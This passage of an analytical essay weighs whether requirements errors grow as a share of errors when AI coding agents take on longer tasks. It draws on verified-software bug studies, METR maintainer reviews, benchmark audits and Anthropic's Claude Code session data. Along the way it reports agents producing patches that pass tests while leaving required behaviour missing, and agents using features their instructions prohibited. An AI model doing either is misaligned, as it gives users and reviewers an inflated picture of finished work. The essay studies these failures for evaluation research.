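Requirements can also take up a larger share of supervision as the total shrinks. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how AI agents wrote encryption and networking software together with machine-checked proofs about it. The human supervisor wrote no code or proofs. One encryption scheme, FrodoKEM, took about six hours of supervision, compared with an estimated 240 hours for a junior developer to write and prove something similar. Including the time spent on review and on preparing the agents' instructions reduces the saving from about fortyfold to closer to twentyfold. Philipp calls this single comparison illustrative only. The supervisor's main remaining duty was to check the specification against the published standard.

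Philipp does not break down the hours, so the figures in this example are invented. If the junior developer had spent 12 of the 240 hours checking requirements and the supervisor had spent 4 of the 6, the share of time spent on checking requirements would have risen from 5% to 67%, while the hours spent on it fell by two thirds. A company's engineers could therefore end up spending most of their time on requirements even if requirements caused no more trouble than before.

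This resolves part of the disagreement between the first two views. Krentsel and colleagues forecast that human judgment will become a bottleneck, which is a claim about supervision time, while benchmarks such as SpecBench count errors, so both could be right.

### A formula for the error share

Suppose that a task of t hours has a·t^m requirements errors and b·t^n conformance errors on average. Then

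share = a·t^m / (a·t^m + b·t^n)

Here a and b are the average numbers of requirements errors and conformance errors in a one-hour task, and the exponents m and n determine how quickly each grows with task length t. An exponent of 1 means errors grow in proportion to length. The ratio of requirements errors to conformance errors is (a/b)·t^(m−n), so the share of requirements errors rises with length only if m is greater than n. Real errors may not follow such a simple rule, but it separates the effect of length from the effect of the starting level.

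All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Assumption | Requirements and conformance errors at 1 hour | Share | Requirements and conformance errors at 100 hours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both grow in proportion to length | 0.1 and 0.3 | 25% | 10 and 30 | 25% |
| Requirements errors grow with exponent 1.2 | 0.1 and 0.3 | 25% | 25 and 30 | 46% |
| Both grow in proportion to length, but a better model makes a tenth as many conformance errors | 0.1 and 0.03 | 77% | 10 and 3 | 77% |

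If requirements errors grow with an exponent of 1.2, a task 100 times as long has about 250 times as many of them, compared with 100 times as many for an exponent of 1. The share can also rise when requirements errors grow only in proportion to task length, if conformance errors grow more slowly. The curve that Ord accepted might suggest that they do.

The last row has the same number of requirements errors as the first. The share is three times as high only because the model makes fewer errors of the other kind, so the work is better overall.

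### Longer tasks and better models

People tend to give longer tasks to better models, which makes it hard to separate the effect of task length from the effect of model quality in records of ordinary use. Suppose that each year's new model makes a tenth as many conformance errors per hour as the last, and that users respond by giving it tasks ten times as long. With the starting numbers in the table, the share would be 25% for one-hour tasks in the first year, 77% for ten-hour tasks in the second and 97% for 100-hour tasks in the third. A chart of the share against task length would rise steeply, even though length had no effect on the share. To find the effect of length, researchers have to give the same model tasks of different lengths.

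Kwa and colleagues ran into this problem when they sorted 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by the later model o1 into categories. Repeating an action that had already failed was the main problem in 12 of GPT-4's runs but only 2 of o1's, while giving up too early rose from 8 runs to 16. That number could have risen even if o1 was no more prone to giving up. As Kwa and colleagues point out, o1 succeeded at more tasks, so its failures came from harder ones. And because the samples were about the same size, a fall in one category had to be matched by a rise in others.

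*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested one model, Claude Opus 4.8, on two sets of real software issues. Fixes in the first set changed an average of 2 functions and 14 lines of code, and those in the second changed an average of 9 functions and 146 lines. In one condition the agent received only the issue description. In another it also received a correct specification in structured English. The last row of the table is calculated from the paper's results.

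| | Smaller fixes | Larger fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the hidden tests with the issue alone | 85.0% | 61.2% |
| Passed with the specification as well | 97.8% | 73.1% |
| Proportion of failures that the specification removed | 85% | 31% |

The specification raised the success rate by 12 or 13 percentage points in both sets, but many more failures remained on the larger fixes. If the failures it removed were due to missing or misunderstood requirements, such failures made up a smaller share of all failures on the larger fixes, which is the opposite of what the first view predicts.

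The calculation overstates requirements errors in both sets, because a clear specification also prevents misreadings, which are conformance errors. The specification also identified which parts of the code to change, but that doesn't explain the difference. When the agent was told only where to make the change, its success rate rose to 88.2% on the smaller fixes and stayed at 61.2% on the larger ones.

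Specifications in a formal language helped less consistently. The agent did better with them on smaller fixes but slightly worse on larger ones, with success rates of 56 to 60%. Ma and colleagues suspect that these specifications, which cover the core of the change, drew the agent's attention away from the rest of it.

The formal specifications that the agent had to write itself were also worse for larger fixes. Depending on the formal language, 46 to 61% passed an audit by AI reviewers on the smaller fixes and 31 to 49% on the larger ones. Most of the rejected specifications left part of the required behaviour unconstrained. An agent's specification is its own reading of the issue, so these faults are conformance errors unless the issue left the behaviour out.

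This is only one comparison, and the two sets differ in more than size. The agent may have memorized some of the fixes, a risk that Ma and colleagues raise about such benchmarks. Even the larger fixes are small compared with a month's work, so the result is only weak evidence about whether requirements errors become more prominent later on.

### When proof removes the conformance errors

If a program has no conformance errors, a single requirements error makes the share 100%. Formally verified software comes close to this limit.

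*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified systems that keep data consistent across several servers. In more than eight months of reading code and running tests, the researchers found 16 bugs. None was in the verified protocols, the rules the servers follow to stay in agreement. A year of bug reports for four unverified systems included 555 bugs, 12 of them in protocols. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, because the verified systems were research prototypes with far fewer features and users.

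Eleven of the 16 bugs involved the layer that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. One system relied on the network to deliver every message exactly once, but used a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. Three more bugs were in the verification tools. One tool reported that a program had passed whenever the prover crashed, even if the program was obviously wrong. Only two bugs were in specifications.

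The error share for these systems depends on which bugs are counted. The specifications had two bugs and the verified protocols had none, so counting only those gives a share of 100%. If the 11 bugs in the connecting layer count as conformance errors, the share is 2 out of 13, or 15%. But Fonseca and colleagues trace all 11 to a mismatch between how that layer behaved and what the verified code assumed about it, which makes them environment gaps, and the formula excludes those. Once the protocols had been verified, wrong assumptions about the environment caused many more bugs than wrong specifications did.

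Even the count of two can be disputed. One error was that the specification of the IronFleet system did not require each request to take effect exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the code that discards duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that applications could remove duplicates themselves, and they added a comment to the code to say so. The other error was in an example client program, where an assertion checked the wrong variable and so could never fail. Neither error made the existing programs misbehave.

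Three systems and 16 bugs are a small sample. The systems also implemented published protocols, so researchers had settled most of the requirements years earlier, which probably kept specification errors rare.

Later work on verified software found a similar pattern. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) places CompCert's known bugs in its specification and in parts that its developers trusted without verifying. Most were in the last stage, which prints the machine instructions. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes how an AI agent attacked a file-compression program that other agents had written and proved correct. In 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory faults in the program's own code. It found one in the software that runs Lean programs, and it also found a crash in an unverified part of the compression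 program that reads archive files.

Requirements errors can make up a high share of errors even when the programs are very short. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) reports non-trivial bugs in the specifications of code that had already passed verification. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited human-written formal specifications for 161 small programming problems and judged 80 of the specifications arguably wrong. The benchmark's authors accepted every finding. The best agent wrote programs and proved them correct for 92% of the sound specifications, so on these tasks wrong specifications were a more common obstacle than the agent's failure to satisfy correct ones.

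In one of Philipp's cases, too, the type of error depends on which document is treated as the specification. An agent wrote software for SSH, a protocol for secure connections, and swapped two fields in the calculation of the encryption keys. Every proof succeeded because none of the formal claims covered the order of the fields. The software then failed to exchange its first encrypted message with a standard SSH program. The swap was a conformance error if the specification is the published SSH standard, which gives the correct order, but a requirements error if the specification is only the formal claims.

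### Which long tasks get measured

Testing one model at several task lengths is not enough if a benchmark's long tasks are unlike the long tasks people do at work. METR acknowledges in its January 2026 note that all the tasks in its suite are self-contained, whereas most human tasks that take months require collaboration. None of the suite's tasks involves a back-and-forth with a person. Developers can also train models on any task that a program can grade, so benchmarks made of such tasks tend to overestimate performance on real work.

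*Benchmarking Real Work*, the first of two blog posts on measuring AI capabilities, calls a task "fuzzy" if it is hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because it is hard to tell whether the work achieved it. Its authors think long software projects contain more fuzzy work than short ones. Few fuzzy tasks end up in benchmarks, because they are hard to grade. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* gives the same explanation for why benchmarks favour "clean" tasks, and also suggests testing AI on work that people actually do.

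This kind of selection could hide a real trend. Suppose that requirements errors make up 10% of the errors on clear tasks and 60% on fuzzy ones, whatever their length, and that 10% of one-hour tasks and 80% of 100-hour tasks are fuzzy. If clear and fuzzy tasks of the same length have the same number of errors, the true share rises from 15% to 50%. A benchmark that contained only clear tasks would show 10% at both lengths. These numbers are invented too, but such a benchmark would understate the rise whenever fuzzy tasks are more common among long tasks and have more requirements errors.

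Kwa and colleagues checked whether less tidy tasks gave different results. They rated the longer tasks in their suite on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task was novel or the environment changed while the agent worked. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved over time at a similar rate on both. The essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* objects that the suite contains only precisely specified tasks that a program can check. In the discussion below the essay, one of the paper's authors pointed to the messiness analysis and other checks. These are a reasonable defence of the trend in capability, but they don't help much with the error share, because a program scored even the messier tasks against criteria someone had already settled.

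As a remedy, *Benchmarking Real Work* proposes collecting tasks from engineers' ordinary work. Before starting a job, an engineer saves a copy of the code and writes down roughly what the job is meant to achieve. After finishing, the engineer saves the solution. An AI then expands the rough statement into a full specification and drafts conditions for judging the result, which a person checks. An agent attempts the job from the saved code, and another AI or the engineer grades the result.

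An engineer who has just done the job can grade the agent's work relatively quickly, for instance by deciding whether it could have replaced their own. The authors expect this to take less than 5% of the time needed to create the task. For a 40-hour job that would be under two hours, so about 20 gradings would take as long as doing the job once. The authors accept that some work, such as exploratory research or writing strategy documents, would still be hard to grade this way.

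As proposed, the method would still miss many requirements errors, because the agent receives the full specification that the engineer's work produced. But the method also keeps the rough statement from before that work began. Researchers could give one model the rough statement in some runs and the full specification in others, then judge both sets of results against the full specification. Failures that occurred only with the rough statement would show how much the missing requirements mattered. Repeating this with the same model on jobs of an hour, a day and a month would measure the trend that the first two views disagree about.

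The companion post, *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios*, proposes recording several attributes of each task besides the time a person needs. One is the combined cost of human and AI labour, which would be easier to collect for long jobs because few engineers now want to do them without AI. Another is how much information a person gives the AI when they do the task together. If researchers recorded separately how much of that information concerned what the result should be, they could directly compare the requirements work in short and long tasks. They would still have to record the hours that work took, because a short answer from a stakeholder can follow a long discussion.

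## What human reviewers and benchmark audits find beyond the tests

The views also differ on why people reject work that passes its tests. These rejections support the first view if the usual cause is a requirement nobody wrote down, and the second if it is an ordinary mistake that the tests missed. Most of the evidence comes from open-source software, where anyone can propose a change to the code, called a patch or pull request. Maintainers decide whether to merge it, so they are the project's stakeholders.

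Much of the evidence comes from one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks from 12 Python projects. The agent receives an issue (a user's report of a bug or missing feature) and the code from before the fix. Its patch passes if it succeeds on hidden tests from the human developers' own fix.

### Maintainers' verdicts on patches that had passed

In March 2026 METR published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 such patches, written by five AI models for 95 issues. Two of the maintainers came from the machine learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They weren't told who or what had written each patch. They either accepted a patch or requested changes and gave a main reason.

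To measure how strict the maintainers were, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scored 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates averaged about 24 percentage points below the automated scores, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

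The 68% baseline also shows that a rejection doesn't prove a patch broke a fixed requirement, since the maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had once approved. On average, they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to acceptable, so many of these disagreements were probably about minor remaining changes.

The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons. Some did not properly resolve the issue, some broke other code, and some were of poor quality, for example because they ignored the project's standards. A patch that doesn't fix the reported bug has a conformance error that went undetected because of an evaluation gap, and the same is usually true of a patch that breaks other code. Only the quality rejections are likely to involve requirements errors. The news site The Decoder emphasized that many of the rejections were due to basic functional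 errors, not just style.

The reasons for failure also changed between models. Claude 4 Opus had hardly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failed patches passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. Quality therefore accounted for a larger share of the failures even though the work had improved. In the same way, the share of requirements errors can rise without an increase in their number.

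METR found only weak evidence that the gap between automated scores and merge rates was widening over time. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, with a standard error of 5.5. The difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that were the best available at release. For scikit-learn, the gap narrowed over time.

The agents had only one attempt, whereas human contributors can normally revise their work after a review. METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of satisfying the maintainers, and expects better prompting to solve many of the quality problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, so current models may do considerably better. However, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

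METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. The second horizon would be much shorter even if maintainers rejected half of the passing patches at every task length, so the difference does not show that they reject a larger share on longer tasks.

### What larger patches lacked

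An earlier comparison, METR's *Research Update* from August 2025, used larger tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib and 3 from the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The projects' developers had taken 20 minutes to four hours on each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent passed the developers' tests in 38% of its runs.

METR staff then read one patch for each of 15 tasks. Four of the patches had passed the tests, but none of the 15 was ready to merge. The staff estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to repair a patch. For patches that had passed, the estimate was 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original work took. The table lists the faults they found. The counts come from METR's percentages, and the last column is based on the instructions METR gave the agent.

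| Fault | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) | Did the agent's instructions cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 11 | 1 | Yes, in the issue |
| Too few tests | 10 | 4 | Partly; they asked the agent to test its work but not to what standard |
| Missing or substandard documentation | 8 of the 9 that needed it | 3 | No |
| Linting, formatting or typing problems | 8 | 3 | Yes; they said to run any linting steps in the project |
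| Other quality problems, such as verbose code | 7 | 2 | No |

Apart from faults in the core function, each kind of fault was roughly as common in patches that passed the tests as in patches that failed them. Passing the tests is therefore a poor indicator of whether a patch meets a project's other standards.

The agent had instructions to run a linter, a program that checks code for style and likely mistakes, yet three of the four passing patches still had problems of this kind. *ProjDevBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole projects, also found agents using programming features that the instructions had prohibited. These are conformance errors by any definition, and they show that agents do not always follow written standards.

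Acceptance was lower in the METR study with longer tasks, but METR warns that the two studies are not strictly comparable. In the March study, where the human patches changed about 17 lines on average, maintainers would have accepted about half of the passing AI patches. In the August study, where the human patches changed more than 500 lines, reviewers accepted none. The August reviewers were METR staff who knew that an AI had written the patches, and they did not review any human patches, which would have shown how strict they were. They also counted missing tests as a fault, but this alone does not explain the difference, because every patch had at least three of the five kinds of fault.

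Reviewers can be less willing to accept a patch when they know an AI wrote it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed code reviewers on how willing they were to accept revisions that had passed all automated checks. When a revision reorganized code without changing what it did, 146 respondents were less willing to accept it from an AI than from a person, and 21 were more willing.

The August sample was also tiny. If half of such passing patches were acceptable, reviewers would still reject four in a row one time in sixteen. Even a reliable curve would show only how rejections vary with task length, not how many were due to requirements errors.

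### Rejections in ordinary projects

Records of real pull requests avoid these artificial conditions, but maintainers often don't explain their decisions. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) examined 654 rejected pull requests by agents and people, and 67.9% had no clear feedback from reviewers. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers closed, without any comment, most of the pull requests they had labelled as low-quality AI work.

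When the reason for a rejection is visible, it is often neither kind of error. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) classified 353 rejected pull requests written by agents. Technical failures, such as failed tests, accounted for 35.7%. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplicating someone else's work or going inactive, and 33.1% had no discernible reason. The clearest requirements errors are probably the "unwanted features" in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), which based its classification on 600 rejected pull requests. These features may work exactly as described, but the maintainers don't want them.

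Maintainers don't always enforce their standards either. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects had merged 73.5% of the agent-written pull requests it studied, including many that introduced new warnings from the code checker Pylint. A maintainer who knowingly merges such a patch is treating the rule it breaks as a preference rather than a requirement.

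### When the benchmark is at fault

Benchmark tests can also reject correct solutions. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench. They flagged 38.3% for underspecified issues and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks, including any that even one of three reviewers had rated seriously flawed, and chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest. In one flawed task, the issue described a setting that had no effect, but the test required a warning with exact wording that the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent could not see.

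Epoch AI later judged the error rate of the screened version to be relatively low. But OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too "narrow" and required particular details of the solution. One test required a function named get_annotation, which the issue did not mention. In another 18.8%, the tests were too "wide" and checked for functionality the task didn't describe.

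OpenAI had picked tasks that were difficult for its model, so 59.4% is not the rate for the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed tasks alone make up 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. These flaws could affect the results of the March study, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. In a small check, METR found a valid patch among the failures for only one of 27 issues, and correcting for this rate hardly changed its results. If the tests rejected many more valid patches than this check suggests, METR's merge rates are too low.

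OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has larger tasks, and audited its 731 public tasks in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, with five assigned to each flagged task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). Nobody examined the other 445 tasks as closely, so the true figure may be higher. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after the audit.

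The audit put most of the faults into four categories, two for faults in the tests and two for faults in the prompt. Test faults and prompt faults have different implications for the agent's work.

| OpenAI's category | Where the fault lies | What happens | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Tests | Correct work fails over a detail the prompt left open | None in the work or the prompt |
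| Low-coverage tests | Tests | Incomplete work passes | Conformance error hidden by an evaluation gap |
| Underspecified prompt | Prompt | Work fails for lacking something the agent could not reasonably infer | Requirements error |
| Misleading prompt | Prompt | Work that follows the prompt fails | Requirements error, if the tests reflect what the stakeholders want |

It is not always clear whether a fault lies in the tests or in the prompt. OpenAI notes that its "underspecified prompts" are the category it had earlier called "wide tests". In one of the earlier examples, the developers had fixed three problems with a mathematical function, and the tests covered all three, but the prompt described only one. The tests check too much if the stakeholders wanted only that problem fixed, but the prompt leaves out two requirements if they wanted all three fixed. The task doesn't show which they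 wanted. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a similar conflict in SWE-Bench Pro, where a prompt specified one space and the hidden test required two.

Models can pass some broken tasks. The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro, although only 72.6% of its tasks were sound, even by the lower count of broken tasks. They must therefore have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 7.7% of the benchmark. Low-coverage tests make broken tasks easy to pass. The engineers chose low coverage as the main issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

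*TestJack* looked for incomplete work among 4,487 passing patches from five benchmarks by having AI agents write new tests for them. It kept a test only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it and a second agent agreed that the task required the behaviour it tested. By this standard, 34.4% of the patches were wrong. One task required a new database column to hold the locations of album artwork. The patch never created the column, but it passed because the official test checked only that the program could find the image files.

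The proportion was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 29.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, with the same model and agent software on both. The second view predicts such a rise, because the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are larger and most of these faults are conformance errors. But weaker tests in SWE-Bench Pro could also produce it. By design, the method excludes requirements that an agent could not infer from the task, so it can't show how quickly requirements errors grow.

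### Is an unmet coding standard a requirements error?

Breaking a standard that the prompt does not mention is a requirements error if the specification should have stated the standard, but a conformance error if a competent worker would have known it or looked it up.

*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Jinja, a Python library for generating text such as web pages. Jinja's contribution guide requires an entry in the list of changes with every code change. An agent extended one of Jinja's functions, added tests and updated the function's description. Its patch passed all 171 functional checks but left out the entry, which the task description had not mentioned.

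Such omissions were common. The best of three models passed the functional tests on 72 of 121 tasks, but its patches also met every applicable project norm on only 4 of those. He and colleagues then gave the agent a pre-compiled guide to each project's norms. The agent's average compliance with norms on tests, documentation, style and similar matters rose from 34% to 49%, so missing information was part of the problem. Much of the rest may have arisen because the agent didn't find or follow the guidance, though the guide may also have missed some norms.

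Researchers differ on when a missed requirement is the agent's fault. OpenAI attributes a failure to the prompt only if the agent could not reasonably infer the requirement, and it expects agents to study nearby code and the project's conventions. *SWE-sweep* (2026), a benchmark in which agents look for bugs without an issue to guide them, has a similar rule that the expected behaviour must be clear from the project's own files, unless the actual behaviour is plainly wrong, such as a crash or the deletion of a user's data.

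When a patch doesn't meet a requirement that the prompt leaves unstated, *TestJack* attributes the fault to the patch if at least half of the models that pass the task meet that requirement, and to the prompt otherwise. For example, one prompt for a scrolling text display did not specify whether the display counts as "following the end" when automatic scrolling is off. All 30 patches treated it as following, but the reference solution did not, so *TestJack* attributed the fault to the prompt.

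This rule avoids relying on anyone's opinion of what is obvious, but models may skip even a clear requirement because they get no credit for meeting it. The results also depend on which models vote, so as models improve, the same omission from the same prompt can change from a requirements error to a conformance error.

One patch that METR reviewed in August 2025 shows how much the choice matters. The task was to write a function that cuts text without splitting characters such as emoji, which a computer may store in several pieces. The patch passed all the developers' tests, but the reviewer found four kinds of fault and estimated that they would take 15 minutes to fix. The table classifies the faults by what counts as part of the specification, assuming that the project has written rules for tests and documentation.

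| Fault in the patch | Only the agent's instructions | Also the project's written rules | Also what a competent contributor would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linting, formatting or typing problems | Conformance | Conformance | Conformance |
| Too few tests | Requirements | Conformance | Conformance |
| Inadequate documentation | Requirements | Conformance | Conformance |
| Verbose code that duplicates an existing function | Requirements | Requirements | Conformance |
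| Share of requirements errors | 75% | 25% | 0% |

The same choice affects the results for all four patches that passed their tests. Together they had 13 faults, counting each kind once per patch. Nine of these (69%) are requirements errors if only the agent's instructions count, and none are if a competent contributor's knowledge also counts.

The middle column is the most defensible because an agent can read the rules in a contribution guide. Stakeholders don't need to repeat those rules in every prompt, but they can't reasonably expect an agent to follow a convention the maintainers never wrote down.

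Even a written rule can be open to dispute. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark whose prompts include each project's guidelines for tests, linting and style. One task asked for a new function to handle "all warning logs". Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was the same, but if someone later changed where the function sends its messages, each long warning would be split between two places. Under the grading criteria, this was enough to reject the patch. It is a conformance error if "all warning logs" includes every line of a warning, and a requirements error if the prompt left that open.

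Even if every unmet standard counted as a requirements error, the share of requirements errors would not necessarily rise with task length. Jinja, for example, requires one changelog entry per patch, whether the work took an hour or a week. Errors of that kind would increase much more slowly than task length, and a single instruction could prevent many of them. Rules about how to write each line create more chances for error in a longer patch, but a project can also write those down once and reuse them. The first view is mainly about decisions that no contribution guide can settle, such as which features to build and which matter most, and rejections over coding standards are poor evidence about those decisions.

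## Who makes the requirements decisions when people work with coding agents

Maintainers usually see a patch only after someone has decided what it should do. Records of people working with coding agents cover that earlier stage. If requirements take a growing share of long tasks, the records of longer or more complex tasks should contain more decisions about what to build, made by either the person or the agent.

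The largest set of records belongs to Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code and so has an interest in the agent appearing capable and careful. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify the sessions. Its researchers checked the results against internal data where they could, but for privacy reasons they could not read customers' conversations.

### How often the agent asks and people interrupt

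Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared pauses in which Claude stopped to ask for clarification with pauses in which the person interrupted it, across 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. Claude also rated how complex each goal was. In a parallel analysis of other agents built on Claude, editing a line of code counted as minimal complexity and writing a compiler as high complexity.

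Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. People also interrupted more often as complexity rose, but the increase was smaller.

This is to be expected if complex tasks leave more requirements open, but a complex task is not necessarily a long one. A ten-line change to a payment system can be complex, and correcting a thousand spelling mistakes by hand is simple but takes a long time. An agent could also ask twice as often when writing a compiler as when editing a line and still ask fewer questions per hour of work, because the compiler takes far more than twice as much work.

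The number of questions an agent asks also does not measure how many requirements errors it makes. An agent that asks whether to subtract refunds may prevent an error, while one that guesses wrongly makes the error without adding to the count. Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before it changes anything, may affect the numbers.

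Many of the pauses had nothing to do with requirements. The table lists the common reasons Anthropic found. The last column is inferred from Anthropic's short descriptions of those reasons.

| Who stopped the work | Reason | Share | About what the result should be? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Sometimes; many such choices are technical |
| Claude | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | No |
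| Claude | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Yes |
| Claude | To request missing credentials or access | 12% | No |
| Claude | To get approval before acting | 11% | Sometimes |
| Person | To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% | Sometimes |
| Person | Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | No |
| Person | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | No |
| Person | To take the next step themselves | 7% | No |
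| Person | To change requirements mid-task | 5% | Yes |

Only 13% of Claude's stops and 5% of the interruptions were clearly about requirements. Including the reasons that are only sometimes about requirements would raise those figures to 59% and 37%. The result depends most on how choices between approaches are classified. Asking whether a sales report should go out on the first of the month or wait for late orders is a requirements question, but asking which charting library to use normally isn't.

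These percentages combine simple and complex tasks, so they do not explain why Claude asked more often on complex ones. Most of the extra questions could have been about unclear requests, or about passwords and test results, which complex tasks also need more of.

### Why people intervened less

Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same period, Claude's success rate doubled on the hardest of four task categories.

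The fall could mean that Claude had become better at inferring what people wanted, that it made fewer ordinary mistakes, that staff wrote better prompts, or that they paid less attention. The higher success rate is evidence that inattention was not the whole explanation. It is not conclusive, because Claude judged success from the session record, which would not reveal a missing requirement that nobody had noticed. The figure also combines all kinds of intervention, so it cannot be used to tell whether the share involving requirements rose or fell.

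Customers' habits suggest that people supervise Claude differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, where a turn is everything the agent does between one prompt and the next. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving every action and instead watch for something that needs redirecting. They may also attempt harder tasks.

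Across other agents built on Claude, humans had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. People therefore seem to supervise a smaller proportion of the steps in complex work, even if the agent consults them more often. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes classified actions as having human involvement when they had none.

### Who decides what to build and how

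Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measured who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the person or to Claude. Planning decisions were about what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.

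People made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. This fits the usual picture, in which a person decides what to build and an agent works out how. But the planning category also includes the choice of approach, which is often technical, so the 70% figure only approximates the share of requirements decisions that people made.

The split varied with how much the agent did between prompts. Claude took about 8 actions per turn when the person made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. Claude therefore worked longest without interruption when people decided least about the plan. If longer tasks need more requirements decisions, the agent may make some of them without approval from anyone with authority, and those decisions would not be counted as human work.

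The study also examined what users' knowledge of the subject adds. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify and who corrected whom. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can tell Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notice the case it mishandles at month-end.

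A prompt from a novice led to about 5 actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert. The difference appeared in every kind of work and at every level of estimated task value. Novices' sessions ended in success with firm evidence, such as passing tests or committed code, 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for users at intermediate level and above. These success rates come from comparing sessions matched on kind of work, subject, estimated value, month and the user's broad occupational group.

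Being a programmer mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations succeeded by this measure 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Knowing what the result should be apparently helps more than knowing how to code it. This finding is partly circular, because precise directions raise the expertise rating and probably also make success more likely. It is still useful evidence that well-stated requirements matter, although it does not show that they matter more on longer tasks.

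The sessions were also short, with about four turns in a typical one. The study left out runs with no person present, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. An agent would be most likely to decide requirements on its own in those runs.

In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) found a similar division of labour without using Anthropic's data. They studied the writings of four prominent early adopters of coding agents in 2025. All four set out the purpose, constraints and success criteria before delegating anything. Agents could draft a specification or suggest alternatives but had no authority to decide. In a survey of developers in 2026, agents were much more involved than before, but people remained accountable for the result.

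### Outside records of the same behaviour

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Its results partly contradict Anthropic's. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, a much lower rate than Anthropic had reported, and users interrupted it more often than that, in 3.5 to 5.2% of turns.

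The two studies may have counted differently. Baumann and colleagues' example of a clarification uses a special tool for asking the user questions, while Anthropic's list of stops includes requests for passwords and test results. The users also differ. SWE-chat covers early adopters of one logging tool, and about 16% of its sessions come from the toolmaker's own project.

Claude stopped to ask a question in 6.8% of turns that began with a request to write, restructure or connect code, compared with 2.7% of turns that began with a request to explain or test it. Complex tasks may bring more questions partly because more of them involve building something.

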